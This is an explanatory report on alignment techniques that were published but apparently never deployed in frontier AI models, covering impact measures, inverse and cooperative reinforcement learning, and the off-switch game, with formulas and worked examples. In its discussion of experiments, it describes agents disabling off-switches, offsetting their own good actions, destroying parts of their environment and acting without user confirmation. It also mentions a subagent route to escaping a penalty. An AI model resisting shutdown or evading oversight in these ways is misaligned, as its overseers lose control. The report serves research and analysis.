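# Alignment techniques that were proposed but never deployed in frontier AI models

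## How techniques reach frontier models, and how we can tell when they have not

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers have published techniques for inferring a goal from human behaviour, penalising an agent's side effects, checking a model's reasoning step by step and removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A few alignment techniques have become standard practice. Others were widely cited and did well in experiments, but no leading developer has publicly said that it uses them in a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available at the time.

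This is puzzling, because developers still have safety problems to solve, and one would expect them to adopt a method with good published results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, states that developers still cannot fully prevent their models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as telling a user how to commit a crime (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised from very low to low its estimate of the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend (Anthropic, 2026).

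### Where a technique can enter

A developer builds a frontier model in stages, and any technique has to enter at one of them.

Developers start by gathering pretraining data, which consists of text, images and other material, mostly from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want the model to learn. Safety techniques at this stage work by leaving data out. For example, a model that was never trained on virology papers should be less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

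During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model is fluent and knowledgeable but poor at doing what a user asks.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model further on requests paired with good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers, and the training algorithm makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Much of alignment depends on where that reward comes from.

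In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from human comparisons. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formulation, if $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to request $x$, the chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

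$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

so that equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that about 88% of people will choose $a$. Once the scores fit the comparisons, the reward model can grade millions of new answers that no person ever reads. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, describes two later variants that lean less on people. In constitutional AI, a model generates the training examples by following a written list of principles. Deliberative alignment applies a similar idea to the model's reasoning as well as to its answers.

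For mathematics and programming, developers can often skip the reward model, because a program can check whether the final answer is right or the code runs. A reward that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward. Developers have used outcome rewards heavily since they began training models to write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer. Because an outcome reward doesn't depend on the quality of that reasoning, a model that reaches the right answer by a bad argument still gets the full reward.

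The last place to intervene is run time, when people are using the model. Without changing the model, a developer can add a filter to block dangerous requests, another to block dangerous answers, and a monitor that checks the chain of thought or the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.

All five techniques examined here belong mainly to post-training. Three supply or modify the reward, and two alter a model that has already acquired its knowledge. They should be fairly cheap to try, because a developer can apply them to a base model it already has. A data filter, by contrast, has to be in place before pretraining, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has used a post-training technique. Users notice run-time filters and complain about them, whereas a finished model isn't labeled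 with the terms in its training objective.

### Four ways of not being in use

A technique counts as deployed if a developer's own documents show that the developer used it to train or run a frontier model offered to users. This report uses four terms to distinguish among techniques that do not meet this standard or did not meet it for a time.

- *Stalled*: researchers have published and tested the technique, and there is no public evidence of deployment.
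- *Reversed*: a frontier developer used the technique or seriously tried it, then dropped it.
- *Absorbed*: developers deploy part of the technique, or something like it under another name, without the full original method.
- *Revived*: someone has taken the technique up again after a period in which developers dropped or neglected it.

More than one of these labels can apply to a technique, since one company may adopt a technique that another has dropped. The labels for the five cases below are based on public evidence.

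- Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world (or what can be achieved in it) more than its task requires, took shape between about 2017 and 2020 at Oxford, DeepMind and Oregon State University, and have stalled.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that explains someone's behaviour, got its first standard algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000 and became an alignment proposal there in 2016; the full method has stalled, and people disagree about whether RLHF absorbed it.
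- Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of thought, come from work at DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2023, and are reversed at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in January 2025 that it had tried them without success.
- Representation rerouting, which pushes a model's internal states for harmful content away from their original direction, came in 2024 from the security company Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has stalled.
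- Unlearning of hazardous knowledge, which alters a trained model so that it no longer has or shows what it knew about, say, biological weapons, got its best-known test and method in 2024 from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and a group of academics, and has also stalled.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of deployment is a developer's statement that it used a named technique on a named model. Such statements appear in system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with a new model), in technical reports and occasionally in staff remarks. A research paper from the same company is weaker evidence because it shows only that one team tried the method, but it is sometimes the only evidence available. For the first version of Claude, Chalkidis found no documentation except two earlier research papers on Anthropic's training methods, and had to rely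 on those. A resemblance between a published method and a developer's practice is weaker still, and supports at most the label "absorbed".

Evidence against deployment is harder to come by. DeepSeek's report on process reward models is the good kind: a developer explaining what it tried and why it stopped. For most techniques there is only silence, and how much silence tells us depends on how talkative developers are. Suppose that a developer who uses a technique will say so with probability $d$, and that one who does not use it never claims to. Bayes' rule then gives

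$$\text{odds of use after silence} = (1 - d) \times \text{odds of use before}$$

Silence would lower a 50% probability to about 17% if $d$ were 0.8, but only to about 47% if $d$ were 0.1.

For the training of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, $d$ looks low. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, including its data, computing power and training methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34. Only about half of the 13 companies disclosed their training stages and the objective of each stage, fewer than in earlier editions. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though some of that drop may be due to changes in the index, which replaced more than half of its indicators and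 made several others stricter. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

IBM earned all 34 points, which shows that secrecy on this scale is a choice. But IBM's Granite models are not at the frontier, and Wan and colleagues found that developers were most opaque about the models that used the most computing power by outside estimates, which are the ones that matter here. They suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may keep their computing infrastructure secret because they see it as a competitive advantage.

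The indicators scored models from the first half of 2025, and more recent documents give similarly little detail about training. Anthropic describes the training of three Claude models from autumn 2026 in nearly identical words, writing that each "underwent substantial post-training" to align its behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should act. It also mentions cleaning and filtering the data, "including deduplication and classification". The same web page describes testing in great detail, including roughly 4,100 simulated sessions in which a second model looked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. In Anthropic's much longer system card for Claude Opus 5, the subsections on training data and process, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that improvements in alignment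 ranged from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but it names no technique at either stage. OpenAI's summary of the same model's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, gives quantities in broad bands (more than a million hours of audio, for instance) and describes the audio and video as filtered for quality and safety. None of these passages shows whether the company had used, tried or never considered an impact measure.

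One could reasonably object that safety work is good publicity, so a company might be more willing to mention a safety technique than to describe its data, which would make $d$ higher for the cases that matter here. The index offers some support for this. Eight of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, listed the safety measures they apply in post-training. Eight also described how they protect their models from theft, even though Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information. But a list of safety measures may not be detailed enough to include training objectives, and only three companies published any evaluation of how well their measures work.

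So "stalled" means only that there is no public evidence of any frontier developer using the technique. Because the label covers every frontier developer, a single company quietly using the technique would make it out of date. The label is most reliable when it rests on more than a lack of public evidence, for instance when a developer has explained why it prefers something else.

### What is in common use

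Bengio and colleagues again give the broadest account of current practice. They call RLHF the principal way of fine-tuning models to be helpful and harmless. They also say that almost all state-of-the-art models undergo adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. For this they cite a literature review and a paper on RLHF rather than a count of developers' documents, so the claim is probably right but less well supported than it sounds. Filters and monitors at run time are also widespread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the November 2025 update to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, describe developers layering such safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

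Two research programmes, interpretability and formal verification, have seen little use in production systems. Interpretability studies a model's internal computations, while formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a model satisfies some safety condition. Verification is little used because the proofs do not yet scale to large models. Interpretability has made some progress. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic began examining model internals in 2025 to study whether a model can tell that it is being tested, but this evaluates the model without changing its training.

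They decline to guess about some methods. For example, researchers have worked for years on tools that help people judge answers too complex to check unaided, but they say the extent to which developers use these tools in training the most advanced models "is not publicly known". Of the five cases, only unlearning is among the six families of methods they list for making a model itself safer, and they warn that current unlearning algorithms can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

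A reader could easily mistake evidence that one technique was deployed for evidence that a related one was. Bengio and colleagues write that major developers are now adopting techniques against the misuse of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), including defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Their example is OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which used "some of these techniques". This is not evidence that representation rerouting, a well-known jailbreak defence, was deployed. The two papers they cite for jailbreak defences concern a related but different method, a form of adversarial training that attacks the model's internal representations instead of the wording of its prompts.

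### Six explanations

There are six possible explanations for cases like these. The inventors may have designed their techniques for a different kind of AI from the language models that companies went on to build. Developers may have adopted parts of the techniques under other names, or tried them and found that they did not work well enough. Substitutes may have done the same job more reliably or with fewer resources. Companies may have passed over the techniques because outsiders invented them. Finally, the techniques may only be dormant, and developers will return to them once models or problems change. More than one explanation can hold for the same technique, and the explanations may differ among the five techniques.

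## The view that they were built for a different kind of AI: impact measures

In the late 2010s, many safety researchers expected advanced AI to take the form of a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent observes its surroundings, picks an action from a fixed list and receives a reward calculated by a formula its designer wrote. Researchers designed safety techniques for this kind of agent, mostly by changing the reward formula. Companies then built language models, which learn most of what they know by predicting text, before they receive any reward. On this view, the older techniques stalled because frontier systems lacked the kind of reward formula that most of them changed, not because anyone had refuted them or beaten them in a comparison.

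Impact measures, which penalize an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, are probably the best example. To compute one, a designer needs a description of the world's state, a way for the agent to do nothing, and an estimate of what the agent could still achieve afterwards. A simulated robot has all three built in.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, who helped invent impact measures, also predicted in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that without a reliable and principled way to avoid unnecessary changes to the world, AI would stay confined to narrow domains where a designer can list everything the system should not do. That forecast now looks wrong. Developers sell language-model agents that edit code, send email and manage calendars, and no developer has publicly said that its agents use an impact measure. The forecast did not account for pretraining.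 Language models learn from text that contains many examples of people objecting to side effects such as broken vases and deleted files, so a designer doesn't have to list every unwanted effect from scratch.

### Side effects and the vase

The standard example is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase on the shortest path. The designer rewards the robot only for arriving quickly. Breaking the vase does not lower the reward, but walking around it does because it takes a second or two longer, so the best policy under that reward is to walk through the vase.

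More training doesn't help, because the mistake is in the reward. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) defines these side effects as ones that would still occur if an oracle gave the designer the optimal policy. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would also need penalties for harm to lamps, carpets and cats. Classical AI had a version of this difficulty, called the frame problem. A description of an action has to cover everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

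*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, gave a reason to think a general penalty could work. People have arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. An agent that avoids change in general will therefore avoid most harm, even if nobody told it which changes are harmful. The paper also suggested carrying a learned penalty from one task to another, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

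A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty instead of a ban, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter walk does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase on the way.

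### How the penalty works

Lindner and colleagues write the general form as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $b_t$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference costs. The designer has to choose all three, and each choice turned out to be hard.

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but an agent penalized for every difference from it has a reason to prevent changes that would happen without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it at the end. With a starting-state baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because an eaten dish is an irreversible change.

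An impact measure can compare the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. This fixes the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as an impact at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

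Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed stepwise inaction instead. At each step, the designer compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, an intact vase is the new default, so there is nothing to undo. This comparison can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, a falling vase is the default one step later. The designer therefore has to simulate both acting and doing nothing some way into the future and compare the results there.

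For the measure of deviation, one could ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. That gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, introduced by Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

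Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can reach $s$ from $x$, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1. If the only things that vary in a room are two vases, each intact or broken, there are four states, all reachable while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is 0.75.

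Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner had put the idea forward in a 2018 forum post as TurnTrout, in *Towards a new impact measure*, before the 2019 paper gave it a full treatment. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which need have nothing to do with the task and can even be random. For each one, the agent learns a Q-function: $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that it could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent trains on

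$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator scales the penalty so that it doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Random goals can be useful because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the goal the designer should have written.

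The formula also penalizes the agent for gaining ability, because Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its off-switch can pursue almost any goal better than one about to be switched off, so a penalty only on losses of ability would not discourage it from disabling the switch.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with values of 10 and 8 if the robot does nothing, so the scale is 18. The shortcut through the vase earns a task reward of 1, and the detour earns 0.9.

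| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values afterwards | Change ÷ scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 4 and 8 | 6/18 | $1 - 0.333\lambda$ |
| Detour | 0.9 | 10 and 7 | 1/18 | $0.9 - 0.056\lambda$ |

The detour scores higher than the shortcut when $\lambda \times 5/18$ exceeds 0.1, that is, when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.36. Above $\lambda = 16.2$, the detour's penalty is larger than its reward, so the robot stays where it is. Between those values, the robot walks around the vase without having been told about vases.

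### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The first tests used gridworlds, boards of a few dozen squares where an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each measure of deviation and trained agents for 10,000 episodes, repeating every combination 20 times. They scored the results from 0 for unsafe behaviour to 1 for desired behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. In a third environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner. Both measures scored close to 1 there, while the simpler test of whether the agent could get back scored 0 with every baseline. Stepwise inaction was the only baseline that worked with both measures in every environment.

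These results are weaker than they look. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase on the belt, so those two environments mainly test whether a penalty makes matters worse. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight that gave the best score for each penalty in each environment. The score already reflected what the designer counted as unsafe, so this tuning used some of the knowledge the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

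Turner and colleagues kept their main settings fixed ($\lambda = 0.67$ and 30 random auxiliary rewards) across five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, returning a rescued vase to its belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An ordinary agent failed the first three tests, and relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, but the version that did so could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that had to learn without such a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues thought that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well. In the crate world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough, which supports the idea that the values of different goals rise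 and fall together.

Scaling up was harder. Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and Krakovna and colleagues said the exact version was intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld. Their 2020 method, which rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, ran out of memory in its exact form on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation cut the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1.

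*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a more demanding test, built at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The test is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in blue areas or removing red ones. Green patterns, which are often fragile, neither add nor subtract points. The side-effect score measures how far the green patterns differ from how they would have developed without the agent. The agent never sees this score, and Wainwright and Eckersley considered training on it to be cheating.

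A simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting value left safety quite poor even at its best setting, and with larger penalties the agents drifted towards inaction and never finished their tasks. On boards where some cells spawn new life at random, agents destroyed the spawners to stop them from changing the board, just as the agent in the sushi restaurant took away the customer's dish.

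Six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, which has billions of possible states. They could not generate random rewards state by state, so they had the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a small network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number, which had no intended meaning, as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase it and 3.9 million on the real task with the penalty applied. They compared this agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

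| SafeLife task | Reward, relative to no penalty | Side effects, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

This is a good result for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. Each run took about 8 hours of GPU time, against 6 without the penalty. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and in a later set of runs on the first task the same settings removed only about half of the side effects. On two of the tasks, agents trained with Wainwright and Eckersley's crude penalty disturbed fewer green cells than those trained with attainable utility, but with some loss of reward. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave surprisingly poor results,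 although more had been better in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could only guess why. When they raised the penalty's final weight well above its default, the agent stopped moving.

### What a language model lacks

A language model's world has too many states to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{4699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and relative reachability would need to compare every pair. SafeLife suggests that size alone doesn't rule out attainable utility preservation, which only has to learn a few Q-functions. A worse problem is that most of what matters never appears in the text. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple settings such as gridworlds because they need observable states, whereas advanced agents operate in open-ended environments that nobody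 can fully observe. In one of Osogami's examples, a legal team filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The harm came after the chat, when someone believed the answer and acted on it.

The Q-functions are a practical obstacle too. In SafeLife, the agent could act at random for 100,000 steps and then practise a pointless goal for a million more, because a ruined level can simply be reset. A developer can't let an agent do that with a customer's mailbox. The agent could practise in a sandbox, but every auxiliary goal would need its own round of reinforcement learning on a very large model, and it is far from clear which goals to pick. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three main limitations of the method: the need for auxiliary Q-functions, the lack of a principled way to choose $\lambda$, and the lack of any formal guarantee.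 The paper's own variant of the penalty uses other kinds of score, such as the judgments of smaller models.

It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a chatbot. A gridworld agent can stand still, but a chatbot that gives no answer to a question about chest pain may cause serious harm. For the wider effects of an assistant with millions of users, the inaction baseline would be the world as it would have been without the assistant, which no one can simulate. Theorists can assume such a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from the value that people would get if no agent were deployed, and still uses a robot and a vase as an illustration. Its main definitions assume a finite set of states and a rule for how the world moves between them when no agent is present, though they allow the designer to be unsure of that rule.

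All this fits chatbots better than agents. Frontier developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and an agent that works through software tools has something close to a list of actions. A program can save and compare the states of a calendar or a file system, and not calling a tool is a fairly natural way to do nothing. So some of what impact measures need, which was missing in 2022, is available again, and agents can cause the kind of side effects the measures were meant to prevent. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, calendar and tasks. In one test, a small open model deleted or sent something without the user's confirmation 94 times.

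Kovalenko and Redchych cite relative reachability as earlier work on the same concern, but they did not use an impact measure, even though their office has an explicit state. They labelled each tool by hand as pure computation, read, write or destructive, and trained models on examples in which the agent asks before doing anything destructive. Labelling takes little work, and an office has few kinds of irreversible action. The approach has a limit that the inventors of impact measures would recognise, which is that the habit of asking carried over only partly to tools that the model had not trained on. Kovalenko and Redchych also observe that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly studied side effects when evaluating models, for instance by having a second model imitate the tools so that dangerous actions do no damage. Training against side effects is less common, though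 some developers' written specifications of model behaviour include rules about them.

### Objections from before the shift

Impact measures already had problems before the kind of AI changed, which suggests that the change isn't the whole explanation for why they were never deployed. Lindner and colleagues reviewed the method in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, when they and most others in this literature still had reinforcement learning agents in mind. They considered it promising but found problems with all three design choices.

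No available baseline handled offsetting properly. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive for good offsetting. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to a baseline of inaction from the start, and proposed giving a reward in every state where the task is complete, so that the agent would never gain by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues answered that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other damage. Many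 tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

Doing nothing was a doubtful baseline even before anyone tried to define it for a chatbot. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash caused by doing nothing would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues wrote that researchers would have to find safe baselines for continuous control tasks before they could use impact penalties in them. This problem affects much of robotics, where one would have expected the method to survive if language models had been the only obstacle.

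Paralysis worries me less as a quirk of tuning than it might seem to deserve.

The worked example had a wide range of usable weights, from 0.36 to 16.2, only because the detour barely changed the auxiliary values. If the detour left them at 10 and 2, its penalty would equal the shortcut's, and no weight would make the robot choose the detour. The robot would break the vase below $\lambda = 3$ and do nothing above it. Lindner and colleagues expect this kind of jump in chaotic environments, where even ordinary movements change the details of everything that follows. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they predict consequences more accurately and so find more of these changes.

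The measures also ignore whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A designer can correct this by choosing auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, but that again requires specifying human values, with the same risk of getting them wrong. A commenter in the 2019 forum thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* similarly argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately, and that a good impact measure seemed to need much of a solution to alignment. Stuart Armstrong, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, argued that an agent could often escape the attainable-utility penalty by building a second agent to act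 for it.

These objections would probably have kept impact measures out of general-purpose agents even if those agents had looked as researchers expected. The case isn't overwhelming, because attainable utility preservation went from boards with dozens of states to SafeLife in a little over a year, and developers adopted RLHF when it still had plenty of open problems. But RLHF made models more helpful, which gave companies a reason to tolerate its faults. The most a developer could normally hope for from an impact penalty was to lose no performance. Turner and colleagues warned in 2020 that where the penalty did reduce performance, competition might tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Companies were trying to build AI that could do ambitious things, and a supporter of the research accepted, in a comment on *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, that low-impact AI couldn't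 do really ambitious things for the time being. The supporter valued the work mainly for what it might teach about alignment.

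## The view that they were adopted under another name: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to avoid writing a reward at all, whereas an impact measure corrects one that a designer has already written. An IRL algorithm takes behaviour, usually a person's, and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with a reward and learns how to behave. A developer could then train an AI system on the inferred reward.

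In the early to mid 2010s, alignment researchers expected IRL to be one of their main tools. The naive version of the plan, as Chan (2026) recalls in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, was to run IRL on a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover a reward function representing human values. Reinforcement learning would then be used to train an AI to maximise that function. Chan, who joined this research as an intern at Berkeley in 2017, adds that people knew at the time that the plan had many problems.

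No developer has publicly said that it trained a frontier model with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But RLHF also gets its reward from human behaviour, in the form of comparisons, so on one view frontier models were trained with IRL and the system cards just don't use the name. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review language-model alignment on this basis, and count RLHF as a form of IRL because it infers people's preferences or objectives from their feedback. The view is right about the central idea of IRL, learning a reward from human choices, but mostly wrong about the later proposals, which used IRL to argue that an AI system would let people correct it.

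### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observed behaviour is optimal, meaning that the actor could not have earned more reward by acting differently. Their algorithms search for rewards that make this true, but far too many do. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and dealt with it by a rule of thumb, choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward, which gives no margin, and a computer can solve the resulting problem efficiently. But the rule is the designer's choice, and no amount of data supports it over some other rule.

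Real people also make mistakes, which makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. $R$ is the reward, or what the person wants. The planner $p$ is whatever turns those wants into actions, with all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to work out both parts. Now let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

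$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so someone who competently pursues $R$ behaves exactly like someone who wants the reverse and gets everything backwards. A strong chess player may want to win and be good at it, or want to lose and be hopeless at losing. The two match in every situation, so watching more games doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not settle this tie. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself, and some absurd explanations are barely longer than that. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another is that the person's only wish, at every moment, is to do exactly what they are doing. A realistic account of someone's goals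 and biases is longer than either, and about as long as the same account with both signs reversed. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

The mistake could lead to large losses. If an agent has no idea which reward is the true one, then whatever it does, its loss under some candidate reward will be at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs assumptions about how people act irrationally, and that these can't come from observation alone. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

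### Cooperative IRL and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to turn IRL into an alignment method. It identifies two flaws in plain IRL. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning could come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that they want it. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward. The second is that plain IRL treats the person as an expert working alone. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches does not teach it much, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

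In cooperative IRL, the human and the robot play a game in which both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state of the world and its current beliefs about $\theta$.

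"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, since they are worth slightly more. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. A human who wants to teach the robot makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less in total than two paperclips. A robot that expects to be taught infers that the two kinds are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Expert behaviour is therefore not always the best thing to show a robot, even one that expects to see an expert.

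The safety argument came later the same year, when *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, so that the human can allow the action or press the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

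| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human | $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human to decide whether to switch it off, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, although nobody programmed it to value obedience.

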